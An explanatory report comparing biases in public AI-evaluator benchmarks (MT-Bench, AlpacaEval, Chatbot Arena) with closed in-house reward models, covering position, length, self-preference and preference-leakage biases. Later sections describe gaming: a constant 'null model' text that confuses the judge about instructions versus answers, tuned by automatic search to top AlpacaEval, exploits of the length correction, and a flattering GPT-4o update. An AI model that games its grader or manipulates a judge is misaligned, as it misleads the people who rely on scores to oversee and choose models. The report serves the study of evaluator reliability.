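# Noticing bias in AI evaluators: public leaderboards compared with in-house reward models

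## What AI evaluators are, and what outsiders can see of them

An AI evaluator is a system that scores or ranks an AI model's answers. A simple program can check a sum, but not whether a travel article is engaging or whether medical advice leaves out something the patient needs to know. People can judge these things, but this takes time and money, so researchers and companies now give much of the work to other AI models. These models have their own biases. Some give a longer answer a higher score even when it adds nothing, and some favor whichever of two answers comes first.

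Some AI evaluators are public, meaning anyone can look up their instructions, the answers they scored and the scores they gave. Others, including those used to train the leading commercial models, run inside one company, and only its staff can examine them. It is uncertain whether people find and fix biases in these private evaluators as readily as in public ones, and this depends partly on what companies disclose.

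Evaluators have three main uses. Leaderboards use them to rank models by scoring each model's answers to the same questions. Developers use them to train models. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also use evaluators to check a model before release, but these checks can miss faults. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

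Some evaluation tools are used both to train models and to test them. HealthBench is a public test of 5,000 health conversations, each with marking criteria written by physicians. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested medical models on it. In a further experiment, they trained a model on about 3,500 of the conversations and kept 1,000 for the test. In their main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked answers during training and in the final test. Any bias in that marker would have shaped the trained model and then raised its score.

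### Judges, reward models and rubrics

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers according to written instructions, called the judge prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which helps with mathematics.

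"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" uses a one-paragraph prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt instructs the judge to be impartial, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to explain itself briefly before giving a verdict. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. As the judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

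A reward model has no prompt of this kind. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people (or another AI model) which answer they prefer, and train a language model to reproduce the choices, with a single number as its output in place of text. The usual recipe, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

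$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities, because only the difference between scores matters. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's.

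That expression has no term for quality. If annotators chose the longer answer in most pairs, for whatever reason, the model can reduce its error by adding points for length, and the final score does not show how many points were added that way.

Small errors in a reward model's scores can matter a good deal once training starts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised form of the trained policy, in which the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Taking the ratio for two answers shows that training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\beta \Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference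 in their scores. If $\beta$ is 4 and a reward model gives half a point for some irrelevant feature, an answer with that feature becomes about seven times as likely as it was before, relative to an equally good answer without it.

The word grader covers any automatic scorer that developers use in training: a reward model, an LLM judge with a list of criteria, or a program that runs test cases. The list of criteria is a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and an LLM judge then decided yes or no on each. With weight $w_j$ for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

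$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. That worked somewhat better in their tests, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted towards the mark.

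When an evaluator's weights are visible, people can see what it rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers against a rubric. The researchers had a Gemma model (one of Google's open models) choose between answers using the published constitution for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and fitted the reward model to those choices. The fitted weight on sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a named item in the rubric, the researchers could find its weight and turn it into a penalty. The models they then trained were less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

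A rubric is less effective against biases that nobody thought to list. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that credit an answer for containing something, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and score on HealthBench (at most 0.08 in absolute value). Both findings can be true, because a correlation among answers to the same prompt can disappear when answers to different prompts are pooled.

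### What counts as a bias

Evaluator bias is a systematic effect on scores of a feature that should not count, or a value slant that nobody chose.

Length is the best-known such feature. Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a fair test has to hold the content fixed. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. This doubled each list's length without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

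The pattern has since become more mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Each judge was scored from −1 (always picks the shorter) to +1 (always picks the longer). Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the longer answer was the complete one, all five picked it at least 88% of the time. The paper is one independent researcher's work, and its summary claim that every model leaned towards brevity contradicts the Llama and Gemini scores.

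A judge has position bias when the order of the answers affects its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had one model write two similar answers to each question, then showed them in both orders to judges that were told to ignore order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since a human reader could not have chosen between some of the pairs either. Soumik reports that position bias has become negligible, but he used pairs of identical answers, an easier test that the judges of 2023 already passed by declaring a tie. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which examines judges that handle images as well as text, still found verdicts that changed with the order.

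A value slant is harder to pin down than a length or position bias, where people agree on what an unbiased score would look like. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom". Neither answer is wrong, but the slant is a bias because it came from the choice of starting model and nobody had asked for it.

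### What outsiders can see

Each of these tests requires access to the evaluator, or at least to its scores. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. A closed evaluator is one whose prompts, scores, weights and training data stay inside the company that uses it. The table shows the usual situation, but every column has exceptions.

| What can be released | Public benchmark with an LLM judge | Open-weight reward model | Closed evaluator |
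|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Usually public | Anyone can supply answers to score; outputs from the developer's own training runs are rarely public | Outsiders see only what the finished model writes for them |
| Judge prompt or rubric | Public | Does not apply | Company only |
| Individual scores | Usually public | Anyone can compute them | Company only |
| Evaluator weights | Often closed, because the judge is a commercial model | Public | Company only |
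| Preference data | In part, such as human votes for checking the judge | Sometimes public | Company only |
| Annotator instructions | Sometimes public | Rarely public | Rarely public |

Even a public benchmark can have a part that outsiders can't inspect, because its judge is often a commercial model that the owner can change or retire. Zheng and colleagues published their prompts, 3,000 expert votes and 30,000 conversations with human preferences, but warned that later versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce their example judgments.

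Public preference data are scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. One reason is that data suppliers' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. OpenAI's release of its annotator instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, remains a well-known exception.

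The last column shows the most important gap. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that an outside researcher can find weaknesses in a closed chatbot without the company's help. Nobody outside can do that with a private reward model, which the company may use again to train its next chatbot. Open-weight reward models were rare when they wrote, but there are now enough to fill a public ranking, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench*, built from prompts with one better and one worse answer. Outsiders cannot check how closely these open models resemble the reward models inside the large companies.

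### Four steps of correction

Getting rid of a bias takes four steps: noticing it, tracing it to a cause, correcting it, and checking the correction. An evaluator is revisable to the extent that people can do all four in practice.

Noticing a bias sometimes takes very little access. Soumik only had to query the judges to find the largest bias in his tests, which few researchers had studied. Four of his five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time.

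Attribution means tracing a model's odd behaviour to the evaluator or data that caused it. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned this from its original training text, from example conversations or from a reward model, and outsiders can rarely tell which from its answers alone. Christian and colleagues could trace the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" because they could examine the starting models as well as the reward models. Gemma and Llama showed the same split in their word probabilities before any preference training.

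Correcting a known bias can be easy. Zheng and colleagues handled position bias by running the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. The public leaderboard AlpacaEval adjusts its results for response length. Anyone can attempt such repairs on a public benchmark or an open-weight reward model, but only the owner can repair a closed evaluator.

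Checking is the easiest step to skip. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight reward models on school mathematics. The oldest model favored padded answers. The developers of several newer ones had selected their training data to remove that preference but overcorrected, and those models marked down long correct answers, sometimes below short wrong ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that training pressure may move elsewhere, and that a repair for length is most likely to affect sycophancy or expressed confidence. Checking only for length bias would miss these changes.

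How long a bias can last depends on whether anyone can take these four steps. If people can take all four, the bias is a case of path dependence, the economists' term for an early accident that goes on shaping what follows. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the example of a typewriter layout that stayed in use after the machines it suited had gone. Such a bias is harmful, because other models may have learnt from the biased one by the time anyone finds it, but it is reversible. Value lock-in would be more serious. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses the term for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. A bias that nobody can notice, trace, correct or check could become permanent in this way if companies kept reusing the evaluator, or if models that had absorbed its bias went on to judge their successors.

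## Public benchmarks scored by AI judges: how their biases were found

Public benchmarks with AI judges have existed only since 2023. Papers, web pages and code repositories record who reported each judge bias, when, and using what material. The earliest reports are about position bias.

### Answer order and MT-Bench

Early in 2023 the team behind Vicuna, an open chatbot, published a blog post in which GPT-4 scored chatbots' answers to 80 questions. The questions and the judge prompt were public. In May, less than three months after GPT-4 came out, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of the two answers often changed the winner. The researchers, from Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and Tencent, had no part in building the benchmark.

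The researchers put each pair of answers into the public prompt twice, once in each order, and counted the questions on which the two verdicts conflicted. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, the verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, they conflicted on 66, and Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. These conflicts occurred even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, a much weaker chatbot, the verdicts conflicted on only 4 of the 80 questions, so order mattered most when the answers were close in quality.

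Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. They had the judge write its explanation before its scores, took several samples and averaged the scores over both orders of the answers. To test this, three of them labelled all 80 comparisons by hand. GPT-4's agreement with their majority label rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, while a single human annotator averaged 71.7%. When a person judged the fifth of the comparisons on which GPT-4 was least consistent, agreement rose to 73.8%. The team released the labels and the code.

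The Vicuna team's own paper followed in June 2023 and introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. In it, Zheng and colleagues reported position bias and the remedy of counting contradictory verdicts as ties. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also changed the names of the two assistants in the prompt. This reduced how often Claude-v1 favored the first answer from 75.0% of cases to 11.2%, so much of its apparent preference for first place was a preference for the label "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the team left them out of the standard prompt because they quadrupled the cost and might have introduced new biases.

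"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also reports a fault unrelated to answer order. On ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution cut this to 3 of 20.

As a judge, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, tended to favour the second answer in Wang and colleagues' tests but the first in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The prompts and answers both differed, so the direction of a model's position bias is probably not fixed. A leaderboard's makers would have to test for it again whenever they rewrote the prompt.

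Larger studies followed. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, September 2023) tested 15 models as judges. In one experiment, the judges ranked shuffled lists of four answers, and the researchers counted how often the first answer listed was also ranked first. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations on 22 tasks. It found that position bias was not due to chance and varied widely between judges and between tasks. The length of the text in the prompt had little effect on the bias, but the gap in quality between the answers had a strong effect, as Wang and colleagues had already seen with 80 questions.

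### Length and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, which a Stanford group launched in 2023, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The group shuffled the order of the answers from the start but did not control for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. On the first version of the leaderboard, they warned that GPT-4 and Claude might favor longer answers and might also favor models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs.

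Once developers began to compete on the leaderboard, it became clear that they could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than a human reader's. Early in 2024 several outsiders proposed fixes. A Twitter user called Teortaxes posted one, Viet Hoang Tran Duong posted another on the project's GitHub page, and Balázs Galambosi, an independent researcher, replied there with a third. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presented the official fix that April, with Galambosi as second author. It thanks Duong by name, and the machine-learning community on Twitter for pressing the point.

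Their correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The first step is to fit a logistic regression to verdicts that the judge has already given, which by then covered more than 120 models. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

$$q = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

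Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The first term is the general gap in quality between the models. The second is the effect of length, which the tanh function keeps between $-\phi_{m,b}$ and $+\phi_{m,b}$ because extra length brings less and less benefit. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, so that the effect of an easy instruction is not attributed to the quality of the model.

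The second step sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sigma\big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

Suppose $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1 and two models are equally good, so the first and third terms are zero. If one model's answers are a standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the judge prefers those answers 68% of the time. Removing the length term returns this rate to 50%.

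Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, across all models, and then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, since a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Under the old method, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when brief to 64.3% when wordy. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, still a difference of almost ten points. On the leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and several open models that had gone through preference training fell 8. The researchers regard this as consistent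 with developers of open models having exploited the length bias.

They also checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is encouraging, but its p-value was 0.07, so it may be partly luck. The comparison also uses visitors' votes as the standard, and surface features can sway those votes too.

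Whether a fair comparison should remove the whole effect of length is debatable. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. If longer answers win partly because they contain more information, treating all answers as equally long removes some of the credit they earned.

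### Judges that favor their relatives

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, was harder to establish. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in June 2023 by comparing judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The team drew no conclusion, and explained that a controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

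In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported firmer evidence that LLM judges recognize and favor their own writing. The effect on rankings may be small. When Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five models, all three judges produced the same order. Claude 3 Opus gave itself a somewhat higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo gave it (43.3% against 40.4%), but still ranked GPT-4 Turbo first.

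Developers often train a small "student" model on a large model's answers. If the large model, or one closely related to it, later acts as the judge, it may also favor the student for giving answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this bias, about two years after AlpacaEval's makers had warned of it.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. They started from small models that had had no instruction training, since such training might already have included another model's outputs. Their score for a pair of students $i$ and $j$ is

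$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right),$$

where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that student $i$ gets from the model that taught it, and $\bar W_i$ is the average of the win rates that it gets from the two teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, and so gives the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. The score fell as the link between teacher and judge weakened, to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers and 2.8% when they came from an older series. It rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and there was no safe threshold. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers instead of writing them for the small model to copy.

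The main result cannot show which judge is biased, because one student's win is the other's loss and the score measures only how far the two judges disagree. Every high score in the main experiment came from a pair that included Gemini, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Either a strong bias in Gemini alone or similar preferences in GPT-4o and Llama would produce this pattern.

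The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers, but a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for a good part of the bias. The researchers also tried to correct the bias, but telling the judge about the problem didn't help, and paraphrasing the answers slightly increased the imbalance in its errors. The best method, which adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, cut that imbalance from 17.8 to 7.3.

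It is still unclear how much this bias affects real leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, than on Chatbot Arena. The shift is small, and the sample is tiny because few developers say which model wrote their training data.

### Which biases remain in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 21 judges in March and April 2026. The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench, the bias had almost vanished in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004). It was larger in GPT-5.4 (0.083) than in the two-year-old GPT-4o (0.045), and larger still in Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) and the small Qwen 3 8B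 (0.192). So position bias remains, although Soumik's easier test had suggested otherwise.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges they tested for consistency. It nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again in the same order. A company that checked only repeatability would have rated it excellent.

The 2026 studies disagree about length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. Their judges included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two that preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. Soumik's test is better because it held the content fixed. The near-zero correlations are also a little strange. If people prefer longer answers, as Dubois and colleagues say, a judge that usually agrees with people should prefer them too. Norman and colleagues warn against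 concluding that length bias has gone, since they used one prompt and only English text, and switched off the built-in reasoning of the models that have it.

Other biases persist. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges that handle images were even more prone to favor wordy answers than answers in a particular position, and they tended to score their own outputs higher. Soumik found that judges prefer formatted text, and released the test pairs and stored results so others can repeat the measurement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) both treat self-preference as unsolved.

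Old public data can also bring a benchmark's headline claims back into question. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 expert comparisons from MT-Bench to recalculate how well judges agree with people. They used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

with $p_o$ standing for the share of cases in which judge and expert agreed, and $p_e$ for the share in which luck alone would have made them agree. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues blame chance agreement, which they put at about one third. Yet with those figures the formula gives 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the percentage. Either way, "over 80% agreement" sounds better than it is.

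AlpacaEval is less well maintained. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page by the software vendor Klu, the official leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024. If so, its last update came before researchers measured preference leakage and could not have accounted for it. Although anyone can still correct a public benchmark, its flaws remain unless someone chooses to fix them.

### How much of this was due to openness

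| Bias | Who reported it, and when | Material they used | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside academics in May 2023 (Wang and colleagues); MT-Bench's makers in June 2023 (Zheng and colleagues) | Public questions and judge prompt | Judges see both orders |
| Length | AlpacaEval's makers in a 2023 warning; outsiders proposed repairs in early 2024 | Stored answers and verdicts for over 120 models | Length-controlled scores, April 2024 (Dubois and colleagues) |
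| Self-preference | MT-Bench's makers in June 2023, without a firm result; outside academics in 2024 | Judges' verdicts, with human votes for comparison | Researchers were still testing remedies in 2026 |
| Preference leakage | AlpacaEval's makers in a 2023 warning; outside academics measured it in February 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Public questions, and students that the researchers trained themselves | Partial repairs in experiments |

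The benchmarks' makers found or suspected most of the biases themselves, so these dates don't show that openness led to the discoveries. Zheng and colleagues did not need to publish MT-Bench to test it. A company could run the same swap test on a private judge in an afternoon without reporting the result. Academics gain by publishing the flaws in their own benchmark, while a company selling a model has less reason to disclose such flaws.

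The biases were also discovered in order of how hard they are to measure. Finding a position bias takes two queries per question, and finding a length bias takes a word count. Self-preference is harder to find because the tester needs some other estimate of how good the judge's own answers are. To find preference leakage, the tester also has to know where a model's training data came from. Some of the delay in finding the harder biases would therefore have occurred no matter how much the benchmarks had published.

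Outsiders don't know when company staff first noticed similar biases in private evaluators, so the public record cannot show that people found biases faster in open benchmarks.

The benefits of openness are easier to see in the repairs. Wang and colleagues could test the same prompt that others were using. Dubois and colleagues could compare their regression with outsiders' proposals on the same data, and anyone can check the results. Their method agreed best with Chatbot Arena, but a proposal that scaled the win rate by length was harder to cheat by cutting weak answers short. A private evaluator might well get a repair of the same quality, but outsiders would be unable to check it.

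Preference leakage gives the best hint of how missing information makes bias harder to find. The questions, judge prompts and leaderboard scores were all public, and the leaderboard's makers had suspected the problem from the beginning. But the competing models' training data were not public, and the evidence from real leaderboards is still limited to a few Vicuna models. The comparison is only suggestive, because this bias is also hard to measure for other reasons.

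The openness of public benchmarks did little to help researchers find the causes of the judges' biases. Zheng and colleagues guessed that position bias comes either from the training data or from the models' left-to-right reading of text, but did not investigate further. The judges were commercial models, so nobody outside the companies could examine their training. Results were also harder to check. By the time Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing style, Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5, so they had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge.

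### Can developers game an open judge?

The main objection to open judges is that developers can tune their models to score well with them. The length episode on AlpacaEval suggests that some did, and the correction for length could also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times what the answers deserved.

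In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Texts that merely praised themselves got win rates below 1%. The successful text confused the judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were answers. An automatic search then improved this text by trying small changes and keeping those that the judge rated higher. The final text reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. On MT-Bench it scored 9.55 out of 10, compared with 8.96 for the best model.

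The length correction raised the cheat's win rate from 76.9% because the constant text was short. This is a small public example of what *Reward Bias Substitution* describes in training, where correcting one bias shifts optimization pressure elsewhere.

The researchers assumed that the test questions were private, so they tuned their text on ten or fewer instructions from a different public collection. The text still worked on the benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret is therefore a weak defence against this kind of attack.

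The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of secrecy. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* used the official judge prompts, and its authors could query the judge as often as they liked. Hiding the prompt and limiting queries might have stopped them, though hiding the prompt would also have stopped Wang and colleagues from testing it in 2023. Secrecy probably protects a training grader less, because the policy receives the grader's scores throughout training and can drift towards whatever scores well without seeing the prompt.

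Publishing the answers exposes crude cheating, since anyone who reads a few of the null model's replies will see that they are all the same. Reading them would not catch a subtler attempt, and the researchers warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write answers that look normal.

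## Chatbot Arena: a public leaderboard with private parts

People are the judges on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that AlpacaEval's makers used to check their length correction. The research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Researchers use its votes to test AI judges, and developers can use them to improve their models, so bias in the votes can spread to the AI judges and the models.

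*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote, or "battle", works. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform chooses two models to answer it, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names.

The maintainers turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use for reward models, but here each AI model gets one overall score. They scale the scores to resemble Elo ratings in chess, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51%. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first 240,000 votes agreed well with expert raters.

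### Which parts are public

LMSYS (2024) set out Chatbot Arena's rules in March of that year. The ranking and the code were public. LMSYS promised to publish 20% of the votes periodically, with the prompts and answers, and held back the rest so that developers could not tune their models to the test. A developer could also test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. LMSYS would give the score only to the developer and then remove the model. It promised to release data on these models too, marked "anonymous".

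In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gathered about 2 million public battles from April 2023 to August 2024. About 90% of them came without the conversation and included only the two models' names, the winner, and tags for language and topic. Outsiders can use these records to recalculate a ranking but not to find out why a model won. The researchers also found that the maintainers had left the battles of privately tested models out of the public data, despite the promise.

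### Style control

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place while Claude 3 Opus was sixteenth. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting were part of the reason. For each battle, the maintainers counted the tokens (word fragments) in both answers, along with the headers, lists and pieces of bold text. They then added these features to the regression behind the ranking:

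$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalization a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The new ranking uses only the $\beta$ values, so a model gets no credit for the average effect of its style.

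Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If a unit of the normalized feature is one standard deviation, as is usual, then one standard deviation of extra length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

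Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while the first-place model kept its rank.

Chatbot Arena's correction assumes that length helps every model equally, while AlpacaEval's fits a separate length effect for each model. Both may remove credit that longer answers deserve. LMSYS acknowledged this for its own correction and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

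The maintainers found the effect themselves, but they released the votes, style counts and code so others could repeat the calculation. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emoji and emotional tone. Liu (2026), a blogger, ran his own regression on 140,000 battles from a later release to find out why models win.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (Tsai, 2025) quotes press reports that researchers found in Meta's fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one available to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules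 after Llama 4 incident* says users also noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth with style control switched on.

Outsiders learned all this from the leaderboard, Meta's documentation, the downloadable model and their own battles on the site. They could tell that the two versions differed, but they had no collection of the experimental version's answers and the votes each had won.

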